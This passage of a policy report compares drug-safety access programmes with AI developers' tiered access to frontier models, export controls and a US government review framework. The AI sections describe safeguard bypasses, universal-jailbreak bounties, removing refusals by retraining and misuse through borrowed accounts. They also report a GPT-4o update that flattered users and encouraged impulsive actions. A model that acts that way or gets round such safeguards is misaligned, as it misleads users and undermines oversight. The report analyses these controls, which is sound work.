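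For almost every restriction, data on participants leave out the people it deterred. A psychiatrist who avoids clozapine because of the paperwork never appears in the registry, and neither does the patient who stays on a drug that doesn't work. These people may bear most of the burden, but a survey of participants would find that nearly everyone copes. The lenalidomide reports on delayed prescriptions also leave out people who never got a prescription. To measure the burden, a regulator has to look at everyone with the disease, for example by comparing clozapine prescribing rates with those in countries with lighter rules.

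On 24 February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS, which formally ended on 13 June. The label still carries the warning and the testing schedule, but pharmacists no longer check either one. *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS* (Kuntz, 2025) credits a campaign by a patient group, the Schizophrenia & Psychosis Action Alliance. That claim is based on the group's own press release, though its pressure plausibly helped.

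The programme's central record of blood counts ended with it, so the FDA now has to look for harm in insurance data and voluntary reports. Small changes in risk will be hard to detect. With monitoring, roughly one clozapine patient in 8,000 dies of severe neutropenia. If 20,000 people start the drug in a year, the expected number of deaths is 2.5. If the true risk doubled, it would be five, but five or more deaths would also occur in about one year in nine with no change in risk. An increase in prescriptions should show up much sooner, since pharmacies record every one, so for the first few years the benefits of ending the programme will be easier to measure than any harm.

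### Withholding samples from competitors

By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that had trouble getting samples of brand-name drugs, though not all of these drugs had a REMS. Mylan sued Celgene over samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide, and Celgene settled in 2019. Shared programmes gave companies another way to delay generics. According to AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl*, 37 states sued Reckitt, the maker of the addiction treatment Suboxone, in 2016, alleging that it had not taken part in a legally required shared REMS.

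Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic developer sue a manufacturer that does not supply enough of a drug, normally within 31 days, on reasonable market terms. If the drug has ETASU, the developer must first get FDA authorization, which depends on the developer's plans for handling the drug safely. A court that finds for the developer orders the sale and awards legal costs. If the manufacturer had no legitimate business reason to refuse, the court can add a penalty of up to the manufacturer's revenue from the drug during the delay.

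The penalty matters because delaying competition by a few months is worth far more than the legal fees to the manufacturer of a drug that earns billions of dollars a year. The Act also moved the safety decision from the manufacturer to the FDA, which does not profit from the drug's sales.

### How the restrictions changed or ended

None of these programmes started with a stated exit condition, such as a number of patients treated without serious harm. The FDA changed them for several other reasons:

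| Treatment | What happened | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Clozapine | REMS ended in 2025 | Burden and the failed relaunch, then new studies |
| CAR-T cell therapies | REMS ended in 2025 | Clinical experience and burden |
| Isotretinoin | FDA told makers to ease the rules in 2023 | Burden, after the outage |
| Fast-acting fentanyl | Rules tightened in 2020, production ended in 2024 | Insurance data, then the makers' own decision |
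| Mifepristone | Rules loosened in 2016, 2021 and 2023 | New studies, the pandemic and lawsuits |

CAR-T is the closest example of restrictions being lifted because of experience with the treatment itself. Doctors remove some of a patient's immune cells, modify them to attack a blood cancer and return them. Within days or weeks, the therapy can cause a dangerous inflammatory reaction or damage the nervous system. From the first approval in 2017, the FDA let only certified hospitals give it and required them to keep a drug for the inflammation on site. In June 2025 the agency ended the REMS for all six therapies that had one because it judged that cancer specialists now knew how to recognise and treat the reactions. It also cut the time that patients must stay near the hospital from four weeks to two.

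Clozapine's restrictions lasted 36 years and CAR-T's less than eight, probably in part because CAR-T reactions appear quickly, in hospitals that monitor patients closely and publish their results. The FDA had already approved a newer CAR-T therapy, Aucatzyl, without a REMS in November 2024. When it lifted the restrictions on the older therapies, it kept the label warnings and the 15-year follow-up studies, which can detect slower harms such as second cancers.

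Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, to end an early pregnancy, is the most disputed case. The FDA approved it in 2000 for use up to seven weeks and required patients to receive it in person from a doctor or someone under a doctor's supervision. In 2016 the agency extended the limit to ten weeks, reduced the number of visits and let clinicians other than doctors prescribe it. Doctors' organisations sued over the in-person rule during the pandemic, and the FDA suspended it in April 2021. In January 2023 the agency removed the rule permanently and allowed certified pharmacies to dispense the drug, including by post. Prescribers must still be certified, and patients must sign an agreement.

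Supporters of looser rules point to mifepristone's safety record. By the end of 2022 about 5.9 million American women had taken it, and the FDA had received reports of 32 deaths among them, not all caused by the drug. Canada lifted its special restrictions in 2017, and serious complications in Ontario stayed at a few per 10,000 abortions afterwards. Most REMS lack this kind of before-and-after evidence. Supporters argue that the remaining rules burden patients and clinicians for little gain, and that the FDA leaves more dangerous drugs unrestricted.

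Opponents answer that the FDA weakened its own evidence in 2016, when it stopped requiring prescribers to report serious complications other than deaths. They also argue that without an examination a clinician can misjudge the length of a pregnancy or miss one outside the womb, which can be fatal. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, analysed insurance claims for about 866,000 abortions with the drug and reported in 2025 that 11% of the women had a serious adverse event within 45 days. The drug's label gives a rate below 0.5%. Critics object that the analysis did not identify its data source and counted events such as emergency visits that may not have involved serious harm. The studies that found low rates are also limited, because some lost touch with part of their patients.

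Each side has also sued the FDA. In 2022, doctors opposed to abortion sued in Texas to challenge the drug's approval and the later changes. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2024 that they had no standing, and several Republican-led states then pursued similar claims. In a suit from the other side, a federal judge in Hawaii ruled in October 2025 that the FDA had not properly justified the restrictions it kept in 2023. The judge told the agency to reconsider them but left them in force. At the end of 2025 the FDA was conducting its own review of the drug's safety, under pressure from states that wanted the in-person rule back.

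## How AI developers limit who can use their strongest models

An AI developer can check its model's users at every request, as long as the model runs only on computers the developer controls. By comparison, a certified pharmacy checks a lenalidomide patient about once a month.

### Hosted and downloadable models

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps this file on its own servers or a cloud provider's. Users send requests over the internet, through an app such as ChatGPT or from their own software, and receive only the answers.

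Developers control access through the servers that run their models. When a request arrives, the system identifies the account and looks up its access tier, which determines the models and safeguards that apply. A classifier, a separate AI system trained to detect misuse, can block the request or stop the answer. The developer can record requests and answers and look for patterns across many of them. It can also tighten a safeguard for everybody, or suspend one account, without changing anything on users' computers.

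A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control its use. Anyone can copy the file, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and a little retraining is usually enough to remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer does not see the requests and cannot recall the copies. A licence may forbid misuse, but the developer would rarely learn of a breach. The only effective limit on such a model is the decision whether to publish it. A developer loses control in the same way if somebody steals the weights of a model it hosts.

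In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had already published their own replica. The staged release gave researchers some time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not take back a version once it was published. In 2020 it kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself and offered access through its servers. Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022), which describes letting people use a model in a controlled setting where they can't easily modify it, copy it or turn it to dangerous purposes.

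### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used a much stricter form of structured access in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The model could also write code to exploit many of these flaws. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and gave it to organisations that would use it to repair important software.

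The first members of this programme included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It hoped to release models of this strength to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. This exit condition is vague because Anthropic did not specify how well the safeguards had to work.

Access has widened in steps since then:

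| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Evidence Anthropic had published by then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview | A 244-page model card on abilities and risks, details of some repaired flaws |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Counts of flaws found, checked and repaired |
| 9 June | Everyone, to Fable 5; Glasswing members, to Mythos 5 | Results of attempts to break the safeguards, and how often they triggered |
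| 6 October | Security professionals who apply, to Mythos 5.1 in three tiers | A model card for Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Everyone, to Fable 5.2; approved applicants, to Mythos 5.2 | A new model card, including trials with expert teams in biology |

The April model card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

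Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, provided the evidence for the first expansion. Members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had estimated, or nearly so.

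Anthropic announced 150 new members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), spread across more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most members' code could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

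These figures are good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but almost no evidence about containment, because the progress report has no numbers for misuse or stolen accounts. VKTR reported that an unauthorised group gained access to the model within days of its launch. Even a perfect record with 50 carefully chosen organisations could not have shown what would happen if millions of strangers had access, since some would try to misuse the model from the first day.

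### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it judged its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Work on the safeguards was presumably almost finished by 2 June, but Anthropic had not stated a threshold, so outsiders could not tell what had changed.

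Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. More than 95% of early sessions involved no switch. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which runs without the cybersecurity safeguards.

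A weaker answer is better for the user than a refusal, so Anthropic could make the classifiers oversensitive at first. The 5% is an average, though, and the restrictions mainly affected a few professions. Biologists, for example, initially lost access to the stronger model for most biological questions.

The main evidence for the release came from attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. Outsiders searched for more than 1,000 hours under a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses, but found no universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

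By the rule of three, 1,000 hours of testing without a success gives an upper bound of about three successes per 1,000 hours, or one per 330 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours in less than a week. The bounty therefore could not rule out that a small, determined group would succeed within days of release, and a public model attracts many such groups. The calculation also assumes that the testers were as skilled and motivated as real attackers.

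Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore began keeping all requests to models of this class, including those from business customers, for 30 days.

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to make it suspend both models because of a jailbreak technique. The models were available again from 1 July, with a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

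Anthropic then relaxed the safeguards that were too broad. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept them for work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In September it released an improved Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are distributed the same way (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

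Before the November release, Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken people 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. The model was still poor at judging which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that these results did not cross Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but asks what number would have. Without an answer, each new model can look like a small step from the last, even when the total change is large.

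Biologists have a separate route to the restricted version. In June Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Separating access by field is sensible, because a researcher who designs gene therapies doesn't need a model that can break into networks.

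### Anthropic's tiers for security work

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to an enlarged Cyber Verification Program instead of waiting for an invitation. The program has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
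| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their registration details. The two higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and Red Team applicants must prove their expertise, for example with professional certificates. Approved users face fewer interruptions, but every tier still forbids extortion, election interference and physical damage.

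Anthropic's limits on users are volume caps. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its cap loses the programme's access for all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. If all 200 or so of them filled 25 places each, 5,000 people would have the loosest safeguards. If a thief had a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over each of those accounts in a year, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one theft.

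Anthropic has also widened access by giving customers the model's results instead of the model itself. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users cannot steer the model themselves. That is true of most misuse, but a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, and anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository and have it scanned, so the approach still depends on knowing who the customers are.

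Controlling access is harder when another company runs the servers. Anthropic's programme for verifying cybersecurity users requires, by default, that Anthropic staff can review automated safety flags. In October, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock did not support such reviews, so its customers could join only with a special exemption, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

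### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own programme in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added tiers, and users at the highest level got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company wanted to make its tools widely available to verified defenders, whereas Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

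OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. With the ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 would help users check whether their software had a known flaw but would not write code to exploit it. For verified defenders, it would write that code for testing in their own environment but would still refuse to try it on a live system elsewhere. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would also help with live testing, which penetration testers do with the owner's consent.

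OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. The access tiers therefore controlled how readily the model helped, which is easier to adjust than what it knows. But anyone who gets past the ordinary safeguards has nearly the full capability.

The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two approved tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. OpenAI applies them to the GPT-6 models as follows:

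| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

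The exception is for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. In the Blue column, the loosest terms apply to some of the older GPT-6 models, and the newest ones keep their standard safeguards. In an earlier version of the rules, OpenAI said it was working on extending Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers. In effect, a model starts with the most closely checked users and later reaches others. OpenAI has not published what it must observe before it moves a model down a tier.

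After a company is approved, an administrator still has to give particular employees or projects access, and someone has to switch Daybreak on for each request that uses it. Most of an approved company's work therefore runs with standard safeguards. Companies may not resell the access or build it into products for customers.

An individual can get Blue but normally not Red. According to OpenAI, an applicant must have a paid plan, prove their identity and register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key. Passwords and text-message codes no longer work on the account. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also list the network addresses it will send requests from. OpenAI monitors for misuse at all levels, and some safeguards still apply at the highest one.

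### Usage limits and countries

Developers also limit how much each account may use a model, but usually to share out scarce computing power. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge separately for it after that until it had enough capacity. Max subscribers can use up to half of their weekly limit on Mythos 5.1 and Fable combined.

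Volume caps still affect safety. Distilling a model takes an enormous number of answers, and a criminal scanning thousands of companies for security flaws needs many requests, so a cap slows both and gives the developer more time to notice. It does little to stop a single answer from helping somebody make a weapon. It also applies to each account, so one person can get around it by opening many accounts unless the developer checks identities.

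Developers can also limit access by country. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of supported countries, which do not include China or Russia. Accounts that try to use Anthropic's models from unsupported locations risk a ban, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also excluded companies whose majority owners are in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. Software that disguises a user's location can defeat a simple geofence, so the ownership rule and identity checks probably matter more against determined users.

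### Gradual rollout and the GPT-4o update

Before releasing a new version to everyone, a developer can send it a small share of requests, compare the results with the old version's, and switch those users back if something goes wrong. In principle, this is a very good way to find rare problems. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so a test on 1% of them would have covered 5 million people. A fault affecting one user in 100,000 would have produced about 50 cases.

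On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the model had become sycophantic and praised bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

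OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update got through the company's checks. OpenAI had run its usual automated tests and given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease. Among other changes, the update's training had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the model more agreeable.

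A bigger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured approval and people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them. OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The best part of the episode was how quickly OpenAI reversed the change. A developer can undo a change to a hosted model within a day or so, though it cannot undo what people did on the model's advice in the meantime.

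### A head start for defenders

For cybersecurity, an access tier has an aim beyond avoiding misuse. A flaw in widely used software is harmless once everyone has installed a repair, so it helps if defenders find it first. Ee, Covino and colleagues developed this idea in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They call it differential access and describe three approaches, for increasingly dangerous capabilities:

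- **Promote access**, where the developer makes low-risk tools widely available and encourages defenders to use them.
- **Manage access**, where users have to qualify and the strongest capabilities go to those with the greatest need.
- **Deny by default**, where almost nobody gets the capability except a few trusted defenders.

The choice depends on what the model can do and on the defender's role and competence. Under all three approaches, the developer should put defenders first, so that they can prepare before attackers get similar capabilities. Project Glasswing came close to the third approach, and both companies' current tiers are examples of the second.

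The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75, or about 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected more repairs because the usual 90-day deadline had not yet passed. It also thought its count missed some repairs that nobody had announced.

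The public release of Fable 5 came only nine weeks after Project Glasswing started. At that point, a flaw reported on the project's first day would still have had about four weeks left before the 90-day deadline. Releasing Fable without safeguards would have been reckless. Even with them, the release was a gamble on the classifiers while a large share of the known flaws were still open. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and two other security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop.

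### Who gets in

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies have gained power in the industry by helping decide which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing's first members were mostly very large companies, some of which sell security products. A small competitor without access had to use a weaker model.

Starting with large companies makes sense because they maintain widely used code. A repair to a browser also protects people who don't use Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work. Its lowest access tier is now open to individuals, but the higher tiers are still easier for established firms to enter. A small testing company that lacks the standard credentials needs at least a year of registration, two certified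 testers and evidence of recent work.

Selection was also opaque at first, because Anthropic chose the members itself. It has since published most of its requirements and reasons it may refuse an applicant, including the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days but cannot appeal to an independent body, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. OpenAI also has wide discretion, because it considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community.

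Some discretion is unavoidable because publishing the full test would show attackers how to pass it. An outside reviewer could still check, without publishing the details, whether the companies treat similar applicants alike. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind.

### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Criminals who cannot pass the checks can try to use the account of someone who has. The physical keys, short-lived credentials and lists of approved network addresses make accounts much harder to steal. They do less against an employee who lends access to a friend or sells it, because the sign-in is genuine. Limits on the number of users help, and records of each account's requests may reveal a sudden change in how it is used.

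Verification also establishes who a user is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular system. A licensed tester may be allowed to attack one company's systems but not its neighbour's, and the model usually can't check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Developers could ask for proof of permission for each target, but this would greatly slow down legitimate testers. At present they mostly rely on the user's promise and on their own ability to investigate afterwards, which at least deters people who have submitted a passport.

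### When rivals catch up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those companies published its model's weights, other developers' access tiers would no longer keep that capability from anyone.

On a test of simulated cyberattacks, Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5.1, scored 61.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, though on a different set of tasks. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from Anthropic's ordinary product line, overtook Mythos 5.1 within weeks, scoring 67.6% without its safeguards. This is presumably why the October tiers cover safeguards on several models and not just access to Mythos. Mythos 5.2 has since reached 76.3%.

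Differential access is meant only to provide a delay, and the repairs defenders make during it last. Critics could still object that the limits burden honest users only to delay the inevitable. A stronger objection is that each new model brings new flaws to find, so defenders would need a head start with every generation. They could fall further behind each time if repairs took longer than the gap between one company's restricted release and another's public one.

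## Government limits on the release of AI models

Until June 2026, AI developers mostly decided who could use their strongest models. That month the US government ordered a voluntary review of such models, imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two of them, and asked OpenAI to hold back another. By 9 July the public could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but the government still has not published the rules for the review.

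### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. Section 3 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

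The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether an unreleased model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and choose with the government which "trusted partners" get it next. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for a month, the public would get it about two months after the government did.

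Early access under the order is meant to give defenders a head start, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. It does not require models to pass a test before release, and it sets no consequence if the government's tests go badly.

Section 3 ends with a clause that bars using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement by executive order without a statute. But the clause covers only that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

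### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately barred it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026).

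US citizens could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic controlled every request to its servers, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). It disabled both models for everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

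The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

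That comparison is strong evidence that this jailbreak added little danger. It does not address another concern, reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. Semafor said the concern reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications provider.

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it sent a letter allowing more than 100 named US institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because the government knew who would use it.

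On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company's new classifier against the reported technique also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

Anthropic also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

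### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, wanted OpenAI to start by giving GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners. A source told Axios that they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies.

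It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI's tests suggested that the model was dangerous but not extremely so. The strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI saw reason for a phased release because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. It objected to making a government access process the long-term default because that would keep the best tools from defenders and other users.

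The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

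A source described this to Axios as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that in Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That was formally true of OpenAI, since no law made it wait, but it had a strong reason to agree because it received the request while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline.

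Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House hearing in July that companies were now aware his bureau could restrict the spread of their models if they stayed out of the order's voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Officials showed the framework to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

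People briefed on the framework described some of it to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the tests more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves developers less time to fix problems found in testing.

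The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. A rule that applied only after release would do little, because nobody can recall the copies. Reviewing open models before release would make more sense, and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to them. A voluntary American framework would still have little effect on Chinese developers, who publish some of the strongest open models.

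The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to get the framework's text (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### What the public can check

The five questions from the first section have these answers so far:

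| Question | Export controls | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted? | Nationality, later a list of over 100 institutions | About 20 companies | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Where is the control point? | Anthropic's servers | OpenAI's servers and partner platforms | Secure sites during review, then the developer's servers |
| What evidence comes back? | Tests of the safeguards, mostly unpublished | CAISI's tests and partners' feedback, mostly unpublished | Results of a classified benchmark |
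| Who can revoke permission? | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI formally, officials informally | Unpublished |
| What is the exit condition? | Security concerns resolved, with no stated test | None published | Apart from the time limit, unpublished |

None of the known terms measures how much a model is used. An approved company would have counted as one company whether five or 50,000 of its people used GPT-5.6. Nationality was an even poorer measure of exposure. The nationality rule barred a Canadian accountant but not an American criminal who could have used the same jailbreak. The rule was better suited to the stated concern about foreign intelligence services, but they could use an American's account unless Anthropic checked identities.

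The preview could provide little evidence about misuse. Even if none of 20 companies had misused the model, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar companies that would misuse it would be about one in seven, and vetted companies differ greatly from the public. OpenAI did expect to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of ordinary work, which 20 companies can show quite well. The case for releasing the model to everyone had to rest on deliberate attacks on the safeguards.

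The government did little to let others judge that evidence. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. Kessler told the House that the export controls were based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that is Anthropic's own summary of the results.

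Commerce acted faster than any other regulator discussed so far. Anthropic's models were offline within hours, whereas California took 22 days to suspend Cruise. However, California's rules give a company a deadline for a hearing and require the agency to lift a restriction once the company has fixed the problem. US officials told Anthropic that the limits would end when it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Because there was no stated test, the company had to negotiate to find out what would be enough.

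### The dispute over licensing

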